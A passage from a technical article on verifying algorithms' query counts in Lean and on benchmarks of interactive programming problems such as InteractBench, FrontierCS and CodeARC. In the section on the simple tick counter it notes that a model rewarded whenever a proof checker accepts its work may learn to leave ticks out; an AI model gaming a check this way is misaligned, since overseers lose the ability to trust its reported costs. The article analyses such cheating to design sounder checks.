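  | []      => pure [x]
  | y :: ys => do
      if ← cmp (x, y) then
        return x :: y :: ys
      else
        let rest ← place cmp x ys
        return y :: rest

def insertionSort [Monad m] (cmp : α × α → m Bool) :
    List α → m (List α)
  | []      => pure []
  | x :: xs => do
      let sorted ← insertionSort cmp xs
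      place cmp x sorted
```

The program receives the comparison as the argument `cmp`, which returns its answer wrapped in a monad `m`. The judge chooses `m`, and the program must work for any choice, so it can use the answer only by chaining another step onto it. If the judge supplies TimeM and a `cmp` that ticks once per call, chaining adds up the ticks. The program can't drop the count and keep the answer, as in Wieser's trick, or add ticks of its own, because either would require code specific to TimeM. This technique is called *parametric polymorphism*.

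The two designs are closely related. Prog is a monad, so a judge can supply it as `m`, with the query `le` as the comparison, and get the program's tree. Srinivas reported that Wieser suggested this conversion for proofs about complexity.

Parametric polymorphism is somewhat less secure in Lean than it looks. Lean's classical logic permits a definition that checks whether `m` is TimeM and, if so, reads `ret` without keeping the count. Lean requires such a definition to be marked `noncomputable` and won't compile it, so a judge can exclude this trick by insisting on code that runs. The same trick would gain nothing in Prog, because the program doesn't contain the order until `run` supplies it.

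Montesi thought that, with some effort, both designs might do almost anything interesting. Srinivas disagreed, saying that only Prog supports explicit reductions from one set of queries to another, as well as some lower bounds and circuits, and that it lets an author give the same query several costs. Morrison's version had better automation because it used `mvcgen`, a Lean tool that breaks a claim about a program into smaller proof obligations. Srinivas expected that somebody could adapt this for Prog.

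### Operations a program can do for itself

Srinivas conceded that neither design rules out cheating completely. The insertion sort in his pull request uses a set of queries called `SortOpsInsertHead`, which charges for putting an item at the front of a list as well as for comparing. A program that already has the list can do the same thing without asking:

```lean
let zs ← insertHead x ys     -- one query
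let zs := x :: ys            -- the same list, no query
```

The two lines produce the same list, so any proof that the program is correct works with either. Srinivas calls `insertHead` a *write operation*. Passing `insertHead` as an argument, as in Morrison's design, doesn't help, because the program can still build the list itself.

Comparisons are safe because the program can't work out the reply from what it already knows, since *x* may come before or after *y* depending on the order. But putting *x* at the front of *ys* has only one correct result, which the program can compute itself. Algolean's documentation makes the same exception for a query that returns the determinant of a matrix. Requiring a program to be correct for every possible interactor doesn't exclude one that computes the determinant itself, because there is only one right answer.

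One response is to give the program no direct access to the list. In November 2025 Srinivas suggested leaving an array with the interpreter and offering only queries that read a position, compare two positions or swap them, so that the program could change the array only through queries. He had not implemented this and wasn't sure what such a program should return. A program could still work out the order privately and make only the swaps it needs, as it can when an interface counts copies of items.

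The general problem is that the steps between queries are ordinary Lean functions. Sebastian Ullrich, a Lean developer, told Srinivas that this gives "zero control over the complexity of pure subterms". Ullrich preferred a program that translates ordinary Lean code into TimeM code. It would add a tick at every call to a listed function and prove that removing the ticks gives back the original code. Because it has the source code, such a translator could find the bubble sort inside `cheapSort` and count its comparisons, though its rules for what to count would still be assumptions.

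An author also has to choose carefully how much each query adds to the count. TongKe Xue asked whether multiplying two huge numbers would count as one operation, like multiplying two small ones. If every addition counts as one operation regardless of size, for example, a program can compute 12 + 34 and 5 + 6 with a single addition, 12,005 + 34,006 = 46,011, and read both sums from the result. Srinivas replied that the amount a query adds to the count can depend on the number of digits.

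TimeM and Prog both still require human review. With TimeM, the reviewer checks every line for a missing tick. With Prog, the reviewer reads the declared queries and their costs, then looks for steps in the program that should have been queries. This is less work, but the reviewer still has to read the algorithm. Algolean's documentation describes a definition named `heapsort` whose body is merge sort. Its correctness proof and its bound on comparisons would both be valid, because a trustworthy count can establish that a program stays within its budget but not which algorithm it uses.

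### The case for the simple counter

Yingchareonthawornchai defended TimeM as convenient. Papers on algorithms often describe methods using sets rather than code, and it is usually obvious how long each step takes. The graph definitions in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, have no running time of their own, but an author could use them for breadth-first search and add ticks where they belong. He believed misplaced ticks are easy to correct, while a framework that makes algorithms hard to state would put people off.

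Montesi also wanted to start with something imperfect and document its limits. He proposed building a library of standard operations with vetted tick counts, so that most programs would rarely need ticks of their own. Srinivas replied that larger algorithms would take more work to review, and that newcomers would copy whatever CSLib adopted. He also worried about AI-generated code. That December Nilesh (2025), a Lean user who wanted to enforce a linear time limit, discussed the problem with a language model and arrived at a tick-counting monad. Srinivas told him it was not a good solution.

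The disagreement is largely about who writes the program. If an honest researcher writes it, the main risk is a mistake, which a colleague can find. A model rewarded whenever the proof checker accepts its work may learn to leave ticks out. TimeM can still count queries in that case if the judge writes the ticks and the model's program can't access them, as in Morrison's design.

Montesi judged TimeM ready in December 2025, after changes to the code, and CSLib's documentation from May 2026 still includes it, with its warning. In February it could count only in natural numbers, as Srinivas noted in *Paper on CSLib* (Chou, 2026), but by May it accepted other types. Contributors kept offering sorting algorithms. Wieser estimated in *Contributing other sorting algorithms?* (Goldstein, 2026) that at least four pull requests already contained insertion sort. The CSLib pull request *feat(algorithms):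 add stable insertion sort*, still open in June, used TimeM for another version.

Prog became the basis of Algolean, which Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists as a separate package that depends on CSLib. According to its documentation, Algolean consists of code from several CSLib pull requests, including the one debated in February. Algolean also uses a version of TimeM's counter to add up costs. It is unclear whether CSLib ever merged Morrison's version.

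### A language that can only compare

For a proof about selecting the 7th smallest of 16 items, Cremer defined a small language in which a function can only compare two of its arguments, discard arguments, pass the rest to another function, or return one. The language has no arithmetic or lists, so a program cannot compute between queries and gains nothing if the items are numbers.

In Lean, these programs are data, and a separate definition runs them and counts the comparisons. The theorem uses the condition SelectsWithin(*Q*, *n*, *r*, *w*), which holds if, on every list of *n* distinct natural numbers, program *Q* makes at most *w* comparisons and returns an item that is larger than exactly *r* others in the list. For the 7th smallest of 16, *r* is 6 and *w* is 28.

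Testing every order of 16 items would take about 21 trillion runs, so Cremer uses a checker that reads the program instead. It starts with no known relations and works through the functions, recording what each comparison establishes. If several places call the same function, the checker assumes only the relations that hold at all of them. For a function that must find the item with *r* smaller ones among *m* items, it allows two kinds of step without further comparison:

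- The function may discard an item if at least *m* − *r* others are known to be larger, or at least *r* + 1 are known to be smaller.
- It may return an item if exactly *r* others are known to be smaller and the remaining *m* − 1 − *r* are known to be larger.

In the function that finds the middle of three items, *m* is 3, *r* is 1, and *b* is already known to be smaller than *c*. If the first comparison shows that *a* is smaller than *b*, *b* has one smaller item and one larger, so the function may return it. Otherwise *b* has two larger items, so the function may discard it. The checker would reject the function if it discarded *c* instead, because only one item is known to be smaller than *c* and the rule requires two.

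The checker also computes the number of comparisons, working backwards from the end. Returning an item counts as zero, and a comparison counts as one plus the larger of the counts for its two branches. The count for the function above is two, since it may still have to compare *a* with *c*. The count can be too high, because the checker may include a path that no input follows, but it can't be too low.

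Cremer tested the checker on 70 published algorithms whose exact query counts were known, and it gave the right count for all of them. He also generated 12,046 altered programs, and the checker rejected every one that was wrong or malformed. Such tests can miss errors that nobody thought to generate. The Lean proof doesn't depend on them, because it shows that any program accepted by its own checker satisfies SelectsWithin. Lean's trusted core then runs that checker on the actual program, so the proof doesn't rely on compiled code.

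This security limits each program to one list length. Each function takes a fixed number of items and functions can't call each other in a loop, so the language can't express a merge sort that works on lists of any length. A richer language would need its own rules for recursion, termination and memory. Algolean's documentation cites this as a reason for choosing a lighter design, and adds that theorists often want to leave some operations uncounted. Versions of Turing machines and random-access machines with no uncounted operations are in preparation for Algolean.

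### Keeping costs from affecting answers

*Calf*, short for "cost-aware logical framework", is a type theory for proofs about both the answers and the costs of programs. A program records its own cost with an instruction called `step`. Calf's successor, *decalf*, adds an ordering between programs, so a simpler program can serve as an upper bound on the cost of a more complicated one. Decalf also covers programs that make random choices.

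Their main safeguard is that a program's answer can't depend on its cost. TimeM has no such rule, so a program can run a sort, read `time`, and change its answer if the count exceeds ten. Jonathan Sterling, one of the designers of calf, explained the separation to CSLib contributors in October 2025. In his simplest model, every type has two levels. For a sort, the upper level could contain pairs of a list and a count, and the lower level only the list. A function must act on both levels, and forgetting the counts before applying it must give the same result as forgetting them afterwards. A function that answers "yes" only when the count exceeds ten breaks this rule, because on the lower level it must give the same answer for a list whether the count was five or fifteen.

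Calf can express that merge sort and insertion sort are equal apart from their costs. It has a proposition, called a *phase*, which means "costs are being ignored". If we assume the phase, every `step` disappears and the two sorts are equal, but without it they can differ. Calf leaves the truth of the phase undetermined.

Lean's classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, by which every proposition is either true or false, so the phase must be one or the other. If it is true, every `step` disappears and no program has a cost. If it is false, assuming it implies everything, including that any two programs are equal, so the statement about merge sort and insertion sort means nothing. Sterling therefore warned that a direct translation of calf into Lean would be degenerate. He thought that defining calf's programs as data inside Lean might work, depending on the details. Another possibility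 is a logic that allows excluded middle only in certain parts. Quang Dao mentioned that his student Ian Martin had begun translating calf into Lean but had not finished.

Even a complete translation would not stop a program from hiding queries, because in calf, as in TimeM, the programmer decides where to put each `step`. A judge would still have to withhold the order from the program and provide a comparison that counts each call.

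## How do coding benchmarks run problems whose data must be queried?

The coding benchmarks that include these problems take them from programming contests, which call them *interactive* problems. Most benchmarks leave them out because each problem needs its own interactor, the program that answers the queries, and contest sites rarely publish their interactors.

Interactive problems at first appeared mainly in olympiads. About ten years ago, the Codeforces user PrinceOfPersia wrote that most of them came from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which is for secondary-school students, and that Codeforces did not allow them in its own rounds. Codeforces soon began to allow them. MikeMirzayanov's guide for contestants dates from June 2016, and 220 of the 322 problems in InteractBench now come from Codeforces. University teams also meet interactive problems in the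 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), whose *Judging Notes* (2024) for a regional round in Hong Kong state that the problem set may include some.

### Two ways to connect the solver

In the first set-up, the solver and the interactor are separate programs that exchange lines of text through standard input and standard output, the channels a program normally reads from and writes to. The solver can be written in any language that reads and writes text. But most languages hold output in a buffer and send it in batches, so the solver has to *flush* the buffer after each query. Otherwise the query stays in the buffer, and both programs wait for each other until the judge stops them.

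The IOI usually takes the second approach, in which the solver makes each query by calling a function that returns the reply. These functions belong to a program called a *grader*. The IOI's 2026 grading environment compiles the grader and the contestant's code into one program. This avoids the flushing problem, but Bulgarian Olympic System's *Task types* warns that it is not very secure, since the two parts share memory, and offers a separately compiled manager program as an alternative. Contestants receive a sample grader for practice, but a different grader judges their work.

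### Marks that fall as queries rise

Contests differ in how much they reveal about the query limit. The USACO Guide distinguishes problems that state the target complexity (*Rail*, IOI 2014), problems that state only the maximum number of queries (*Cave*, IOI 2013), and problems that hide the limit (*Scales*, IOI 2015). It advises contestants to use a stated limit as a clue to the solution. For example, a limit of 20 queries on 200,000 cells suggests repeatedly halving the search range.

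A contest can also score solutions on a scale instead of using a single cut-off. In *The Big Prize*, from IOI 2017, up to 200,000 boxes stand in a row, and one holds the most valuable prize. The solver names a box and learns how many boxes to its left, and how many to its right, hold a more valuable prize. The main subtask is worth up to 80 points, depending on the largest number of queries the solver makes on any test.

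| Queries (*q*) | Points |
|---|---|
| At most 5,000 | 80 |
| 5,001 to 6,000 | 80 − (*q* − 5,000)/100 |
| 6,001 to 10,000 | 70 |
| More than 10,000 | 0 |

The problem guarantees that if there are *n* prizes of one type, there are more than *n*² of the next cheaper type, so at most 472 boxes can hold anything but the cheapest prize. A solver can find these boxes one by one with binary search, as in the task of finding the *k*-th zero, using up to 18 queries each. Including some initial queries, this takes roughly 9,000 queries and scores 70 points. Running the searches together, so that each query about a stretch of boxes is used for every search in that stretch, takes about 5,000 queries and gets full marks or close to it. Reading every box in turn could take 200,000 queries and scores zero.

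This kind of scale suits an author who wants to exclude the easy algorithm without requiring the best one. The IOI's rules also let contestants improve their scores gradually. According to *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), each subtask at IOI 2025 counted a contestant's best result from up to 50 submissions.

A problem can score something other than the number of queries. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested models on three IOI tasks with graded scores, because these distinguish between solutions of different quality. In one task, *Message*, the solver sends data past an adversary who can alter 15 of the 31 bits in each packet, and the score depends on how many packets the solver sends. InteractBench, by contrast, only accepts or rejects a program, so exceeding the query limit by one gets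 the same verdict as exceeding it by a million.

### Why most benchmarks leave these problems out

For an ordinary contest problem, a benchmark can run a program on input files and compare its output with the expected output. An interactive problem has no fixed input file, because what the solver reads depends on its queries. Replies recorded from one run work only for solvers that make the same queries in the same order, so using them would restrict solvers to a single path through the decision tree. In the 32-cell example of the *k*-th zero, the replies were 10, 13, 12, 13 and 12. A solver that began by summing cells 1 to 12 would read 10 from the recording, but the right reply is 8.

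*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) did not treat interactive problems specially because they were rare, and noted that correct programs could therefore be rejected and incorrect ones accepted. LiveCodeBench and ICPC-Eval contain no interactive problems. Li and colleagues report that some benchmarks explicitly exclude them to keep the evaluation software simple.

*CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the official judge instead. Its bot submitted each model's program to Codeforces and read the verdict, which let the researchers use the hidden tests and interactors without having copies of them. But with 387 problems, 33 models and up to eight attempts per problem, the evaluation could require about 100,000 submissions. Quan and colleagues capped the attempts partly to avoid burdening the site, and held back the submission software until they had asked Codeforces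 for permission. Li and colleagues write that Codeforces prohibits automated submissions and limits their rate, so other researchers can't easily repeat such a study at scale.

Other benchmarks run a few interactive problems on their own machines. The counts below are from Li and colleagues and may change for benchmarks that regularly add problems.

| Benchmark | Problems | Interactive | Who judges |
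|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 511 | 0 | The benchmark |
| ICPC-Eval | 118 | 0 | The benchmark |
| CodeElo | 408 | 17 | Codeforces |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 584 | 21 | The benchmark |
| LiveOIBench | 403 | 23 | The benchmark |
| InteractBench | 322 | 322 | The benchmark |

Quan and colleagues give their total as 387, not 408. With only about 20 interactive problems, each one accounts for around five percentage points of a model's success rate, which is too coarse to compare similar models.

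### How InteractBench builds its interactors

Li and colleagues selected problems that require several rounds of queries, have a clear protocol, and set a budget that a program can check. Of these, 220 come from Codeforces, 61 from the ICPC, 24 from the IOI and 17 from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They adapted the organisers' judging programs where these had been published, as the IOI's are. For the rest they needed a *generator*, which produces the hidden inputs, and an interactor.

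GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each drafted an input generator from the problem statement, and GPT-5.2 chose between them. The chosen generator produced 100 hidden inputs from fixed seeds, so rerunning it gives the same inputs. The models also drafted interactors from the statement to fit this generator.

The choice of inputs can decide whether a wrong program passes. In Codeforces problem 2036G, a collection contains every number from 1 to *n* twice, except for three that appear once. The program must find those three with at most 150 queries, where *n* can be as large as 10^18. Each query returns the XOR of the entries between two values. XOR compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ, so equal numbers cancel and only the three single ones can affect the reply. Some programs look for the point where the running XOR reaches its final value. This fails if the three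 numbers cancel, as 1, 2^58 and 2^58 + 1 do. Three random numbers up to 10^18 almost never cancel, so a hundred random tests would miss the error. The test generator therefore includes this triple as its third case.

The generator's code also shows why drafts by models need checking. According to a comment, half of the later cases use a power of two, the number below it, and 1, and the XOR of these three numbers is zero. But the XOR of 8, 7 and 1 is 14. The error does little harm here because another branch, which handles a quarter of those cases, searches for triples whose XOR is zero.

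Li and colleagues tested each drafted interactor on 45 programs. Fifteen were human submissions that the official judge had accepted, 15 were human submissions it had rejected, and 15 were *mutants*, made by introducing a small fault into an existing submission. Some mutants follow the protocol but misread a reply or stop too early. Others break a rule by the smallest possible margin, for example by making one query too many, which exposes an interactor whose counter is off by one. An interactor passed only if it matched the official verdicts on all 30 human submissions and rejected every mutant.

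If a draft failed, the models received a record of the failed runs and tried again, up to three times. After that, 31 problems still needed human experts. One was Codeforces problem 1847E, in which every hidden number is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The solver names three positions and receives the area of the triangle whose side lengths are the numbers there, or zero if no such triangle exists. If the replies can't determine all the numbers, the solver must answer −1. The drafted interactor treated any list of four or more numbers as determinable if it contained one valid triangle. But [1, 1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 1, 4] give the same reply to every query, since two sides of length 1 can't form a triangle with a third side of 2 or 4. The interactor therefore rejected solvers that correctly answered −1. The experts wrote a new test for ambiguity and checked it on every possible list of up to nine numbers.

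Matching 30 human verdicts is good evidence that an interactor is correct, but not proof. If all 15 accepted programs use the same algorithm, an interactor could pass while mishandling the queries of a different algorithm, and the benchmark would then unintentionally favour the usual one. As a further check, Li and colleagues submitted up to five model-written programs per problem to the official judges, where the rules allowed, and compared the verdicts.

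### Counting queries and labelling failures

During a test, the solver and the interactor run as two isolated processes, each with its own time and memory limits. The interactor counts the queries and logs the count with the budget, and the surrounding software, called the *harness*, compares the two. The interactor also logs both figures before it first waits for the solver, because the harness may have to stop a stalled run before the interactor can write anything else. A cap much higher than the budget, at least 200,000 queries, ends runs that would otherwise continue indefinitely.

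InteractBench gives each failed run one label, with separate labels for protocol errors, budget overruns, wrong answers, idle runs, crashes, compilation errors, and breaches of the time or memory limit. In one protocol error, a program announced that it was giving its answer and then sent another query. In one overrun, a program had to learn how many coins lie along the routes through a network of pipes. It tried every route, which is the kind of easy algorithm that a budget is meant to exclude. With 20 left-or-right choices per route, it made 1,048,576 queries against a budget of 300,000.

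When several labels could apply, the harness gives protocol errors priority over overruns, and overruns priority over wrong answers. A program that exceeds the budget and also answers wrongly therefore counts as an overrun, so the number of overruns does not show how many programs had the right idea but used too many queries. The IOI's system instead reports excess calls as a form of incorrect output and uses "protocol violation" only for faults such as reading standard input directly when the task forbids it.

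### When the interactor may change the data

Codeforces problem 2096G is a number-guessing game with an adaptive interactor. The hidden number lies between 1 and *n*. In each query, the solver lists an even number of candidates and learns whether the hidden number is in the first half of the list, in the second half, or absent. The solver must send all its queries before it sees any replies, and the interactor then withholds one reply of its choice. The budget is tight, and the solver must use all of it. The number of queries is the smallest *q* for which

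$$3^{\,q-1} \ge n .$$

For nine numbers that is three queries, and the following three work.

| Query | First half | Second half | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 3, 6, 9 |
| 3 | 1, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 9 | 3, 5, 7 |

Any two of the replies identify the number. If the interactor withholds the second reply and the other two are "first half" and "absent", the number must be 3. Other choices also work, such as putting 1, 5 and 9 in the first half of the third query and 3, 4 and 8 in its second half, so even this tight budget allows more than one set of queries.

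Suppose a solver repeats query 1 instead of sending query 3. InteractBench's interactor checks each reply it could withhold and groups the numbers that the other replies don't distinguish. It then withholds the reply that leaves the largest group. Here it withholds the second reply, because the other two give the same information and leave three candidates. The interactor then rejects any guess, because two other numbers fit the replies equally well. Its hidden-input file contains only *n*, and it breaks ties by a fixed rule so that repeated tests give the same result.

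This strategy is exact because the solver has no queries left when the interactor chooses. In a game with more rounds, the reply that leaves the most candidates isn't always the hardest for the solver, and finding the hardest reply can require searching through the rest of the game.

Li and colleagues use an adaptive interactor only where the problem statement permits it, because elsewhere it could reject programs that the official judge accepts. Many contest statements promise that the hidden data are fixed in advance, and a program may rely on that, for example by choosing its queries at random, as randomised quicksort does with its pivots.

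### What fixed inputs miss

A solver with a rare fault will usually pass tests with fixed hidden inputs. The guessing game with 200,000 numbers allows 13 queries. A solver's queries might fail to separate just one pair of numbers, and only when the interactor withholds one particular reply. If the judge chose the hidden number and the withheld reply at random, the solver would fail about one run in 2.6 million, and a set of 100 such tests would have about a 1 in 26,000 chance of detecting the fault. The adaptive interactor searches for the pair and detects the fault every time.

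Query counts have the same weakness. An algorithm that exceeds the budget in the worst case can still pass if it stays within the budget on all 100 of the generator's inputs, just as bubble sort can run quickly on a list that is already sorted.

When the data is fixed, a judge can catch lucky answers by checking the transcript as well as the answer. Li and colleagues include a problem from the ICPC's 2025 Rocky Mountain regional in which the solver must find the *K* strongest of up to 15,000 applicants by comparing them in pairs. The ranking is fixed from the start. The answer must be correct, and the transcript must also contain a certificate, meaning comparisons that prove no other set of *K* applicants is possible. These must show, directly or through a chain of results, that every chosen applicant is stronger than every applicant not chosen. Suppose *K* is 1 and a solver leaves one of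 15,000 applicants out of its comparisons. On random rankings, it would have a more than 99% chance of naming the right winner in all of 100 tests, but under this rule it fails the first test.

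## How well do AI systems work under a query budget, and what do the scores reveal?

The strongest models Li and colleagues tested on InteractBench wrote an acceptable program a little more than half the time. The team tested 16 model configurations, 12 of which reason at length before answering. Each configuration wrote ten C++ programs per problem from the problem statement, without running any of them. *Pass@1* is the chance that one program passes every test, and *pass@5* is the chance that at least one of five does, both averaged over the problems. If two of a model's ten programs for a problem pass, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.2 and its pass@5 is 0.78.

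| Model | Pass@1, all problems | Pass@5, all problems | Pass@1, hard problems | Pass@5, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.554 | 0.752 | 0.367 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.542 | 0.705 | 0.340 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.332 | 0.513 | 0.104 | 0.239 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 0.148 | 0.262 | 0.024 | 0.060 |
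| GPT-4.1 | 0.062 | 0.138 | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The two leading models date from November and December 2025, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones. The table is therefore a better guide to how difficulty varies than to what current models can do.

### Where the failures come from

Most failed programs follow the protocol and stay within the budget but give a wrong answer. Wrong answers make up 62.4% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's failures and 61.2% of GPT-5.2's. Budget overruns make up 11.9% and 10.1%, and protocol errors 12.0% and 15.8%.

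Li and colleagues point out that budget overruns are a larger share of failures for the strongest models than for weaker ones. They suggest that strong models can follow the protocol but still can't manage the budget. The pattern mostly disappears if one counts overruns as a share of all programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exceeds the budget with 5.3% of its programs and GPT-5.2 with 4.6%, compared with 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.0% for GPT-4.1. Overruns are a larger share of the strong models' failures mainly because these models make fewer other errors.

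The overrun figures also understate how much the budget matters. A program that stops at its last permitted query and guesses wrong gets the label "wrong answer", even if a few more queries would have led it to the correct one.

Other failures have little to do with algorithms. About 40% of GPT-OSS-120B's failures are idle runs, and in some of them the program never makes a query. On one graph problem, for example, the program waits for a list of edges that the interactor never sends. A fifth of Claude Opus 4.5's failures are programs that don't compile. When DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning wrote in Python, a template for sending and reading messages raised its pass@1 from 0.060 to 0.131.

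Li and colleagues also let models revise their programs for up to five rounds, using feedback from the failed runs. GPT-5.2 solved 53.1% of the problems in the first round and 67.7% by the fifth. The published percentages imply that protocol errors fell from 21 problems to four, but overruns only from 17 to 14. Some problems may have moved from one kind of failure to another, but feedback seems to have helped the model fix faulty messages far more often than find a strategy that used fewer queries. Writing five independent programs worked slightly better than revising one, with a pass@5 of 70.5%.

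### Revealing the hidden data

To see how much the hidden data matter, Li and colleagues gave five configurations a second version of 150 problems. In this version the program reads all the hidden data at the start, so it needs no queries, but it must still produce the same final answer.

| Model | Pass@1, data revealed | Pass@1, data hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.767 | 0.511 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.560 | 0.313 |
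| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 0.367 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 0.180 | 0.011 |

Every score in the first column corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 150 (GPT-5.2's is 115), which suggests that each configuration wrote only one program per problem in this version. If so, the margin of error for GPT-5.2 is about seven percentage points either way, far less than its drop of nearly 26 points. The drop of under four points for Qwen3-14B with reasoning could be due to chance.

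Slightly less than half of GPT-5.2's drop comes from additional wrong answers, and most of the rest comes from programs that break a rule or crash. Out of every 100 programs, about 19 are labelled as wrong answers when the data are revealed and 31 when they are hidden. Protocol errors, budget overruns and crashes together rise from 2 to 12.

These numbers could reflect two skills, writing a program that exchanges messages correctly and finding a strategy that learns enough from few queries. A third version of the problems, with an interactor but no budget, would help to separate them. Programs that failed even there would have trouble with the messages or the logic, while those that failed only under the budget would have a strategy that uses too many queries.

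The problems themselves also contribute to the gap, because revealing the data brings back the easy algorithms that the interface excludes. A program that can read the whole row can find the *k*-th zero by scanning and counting, and it can solve a task that asks for a hidden list by copying the list. GPT-5.2 may have known only the easy algorithm for some problems, so its score of 0.767 doesn't mean that it knew the intended algorithm for 77% of the problems and then failed to apply it through queries.

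The two versions can rank models differently. When the data are revealed, Qwen3-14B scores about twice as high without reasoning as with it, but without reasoning it almost never succeeds when the data are hidden. An ordinary programming benchmark might therefore mislead someone who wants to know which model can work through an interface.

### Which algorithm did the program use?

A pass shows that a program gave the right answers within the budget on the judge's inputs, but not which strategy it used. With 20 queries to find the *k*-th zero, the program could use ordinary binary search or one of many versions that split the row unevenly. InteractBench labels failures by cause, but its pass rates count all accepted programs alike.

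The model may also have remembered a published solution instead of working one out. Li and colleagues checked for this by averaging scores over problems released from a given year onwards, then moving that year forward. The average changed gradually, with no sudden drop, which is evidence against the score depending on memorised problems from one period. This check can't rule out memorisation of particular solutions.

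Researchers could learn more from records that a benchmark's interactor already keeps. Merge sort makes far fewer comparisons than binary insertion sort on a list that is already sorted, so the query count on such a list would distinguish the two standard programs. If a program were written to disguise its method, a judge would have to read the code, as the language model in AlgoVeri does.

Full transcripts reveal more than query counts do. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of open-ended computing problems, includes two transcripts for a problem called *Permutation Guess*. The interactor holds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a hidden order. In each query, the program submits a sequence of 1,000 numbers, which may include repeats, and learns how many positions match the hidden order. It has to find the order in as few queries as possible.

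For a hidden order of 1, 4, 3, 2, the human experts' program needs four queries:

| Query | Matches | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 is in the left half and 2 in the right half |
| 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 4 is in the left half and 3 in the right half |
| 1, 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 is first and 4 is second |
| 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 is third and 2 is fourth |

This divide-and-conquer method determines which half each number is in, then works within the halves. A program by GPT-5 makes 11 queries on the same example. Four of them repeat earlier queries, so storing the replies would have cut the total to seven. Both programs find the right order, so a pass-or-fail judge with a generous budget would accept both.

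FrontierCS separates them with a graded score. If *Q* is the number of queries, a correct program for the full-size problem scores

$$100 \times \frac{10{,}000 - Q}{10{,}000 - 6{,}000},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. The figure of 10,000 is roughly what a simple program needs if it finds each number by a separate binary search, and the experts' program needs about 6,000. A program that makes 8,000 queries gets 50 points. Neither figure is close to a proven minimum, since counting the leaves of the decision tree rules out only programs with fewer than 856 queries. The scale therefore rewards any algorithm that improves on separate binary searches, but gives no extra credit for doing better than the experts.

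In December 2025, models scored far below human experts on FrontierCS. With one program per problem and no chance to test it, Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 29.4 points, Claude Opus 4.5 15.0 and GPT-5 10.9, while the experts averaged 95.4. These averages cover 107 algorithmic problems, only 51 of them interactive, so they don't isolate how well the models managed queries. Gemini 3.0 Pro's program beat the trivial solution, which defines a score of zero, on 65% of the problems. Mang and colleagues observed that models often produced a working program but missed the algorithm that would have scored well.

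### When the agent asks the questions

In all these tests, a model writes a program that makes the queries. A model can also make the queries itself, as an *agent* that sees the result of each step before choosing the next.

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 1,114 hidden Python functions. The agent starts with ten input-output examples and can run the function on inputs it chooses until it has 30 examples in total. It can also make up to two submissions to a testing tool, which searches for an input on which the agent's program and the hidden function differ. If the tool finds one, the agent sees it and can revise its program.

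The best of the 18 models tested, all now old, was o3-mini. It reproduced 52.7% of the functions when their names were hidden and 59.5% when it could see the names. With the names hidden, it looked at only 16 examples on average, while Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, looked at 29 and reproduced 4.8% of the functions.

Asking its own questions helped o3-mini only a little. When Wei and colleagues limited it to ten examples in total, which left it no questions to ask, its success rate over both versions was 51.3%. The rate was 53.8% with 20 examples and 56.1% with 30. The testing tool probably mattered more, since only 38.9% of o3-mini's first programs passed it, although 67.6% fitted the initial examples.

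One of the hidden functions checks whether the items of a list are all different. The agent first submitted a double loop that compares every pair of items. The testing tool then found a list on which the hidden function reports an error and the double loop doesn't. The error occurs because the hidden function puts the items into a set, and Python sets can't hold some items, such as lists. The agent switched to a set, and its program passed.

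The agent replaced an easy algorithm with a better one because the two behaved differently on unusual inputs, not because its questions were limited. A program that first checked whether each item could go into a set, reported the same error if not, and then ran the double loop should also have passed. CodeARC's success criterion doesn't limit the number of comparisons the submitted program makes.

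### Choosing better questions

An agent can learn more from each query by choosing its queries systematically. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, had a language model write many candidate programs for each CodeARC task and gave each a probability. Their method queries the input whose output is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. If three equally likely candidates all return 5 on one input but return 5, 6 and 7 on another, it queries the second. It then discards every candidate that gave the wrong output.

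The method groups programs that agree on a fixed sample of inputs, and stops when one group has more than half the probability. Suppose the hidden function's group starts with probability *p*, which is at most one half, and every reply is certain to provide at least γ bits of information. One bit means that the reply at least doubles the probability of every group that survives it. With exact probabilities, the method then stops after at most

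$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

questions. If *p* is 1/1,024 and γ is 1, that is ten questions. It may stop at the wrong group if some other group started with a higher probability and fits all the replies.

In practice, the probabilities come from a limited sample of programs and are often overconfident. Chan and Cotterell tested six small open models with the same limit of 30 examples. With ten starting examples, their method raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-32B from 29.9% to 41.5%, and that of Olmo3-7B from 11.3% to 33.2%, but lowered that of Ministral-8B from 26.4% to 22.6%. The original agent could also use the testing tool twice, whereas their method submitted a single final program.

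Better questions accounted for only part of the improvement. Other ways of choosing inputs within the same method reached about the same accuracy but used more questions. Choosing inputs well can save an agent questions, but it still needs a model that can write the right program.

Because the method groups programs by their outputs, it also cannot distinguish between algorithms that produce the same outputs. For example, bubble sort and merge sort return the same list for every input, so no question about outputs can separate them.

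### Scoring actions in ARC-AGI-3

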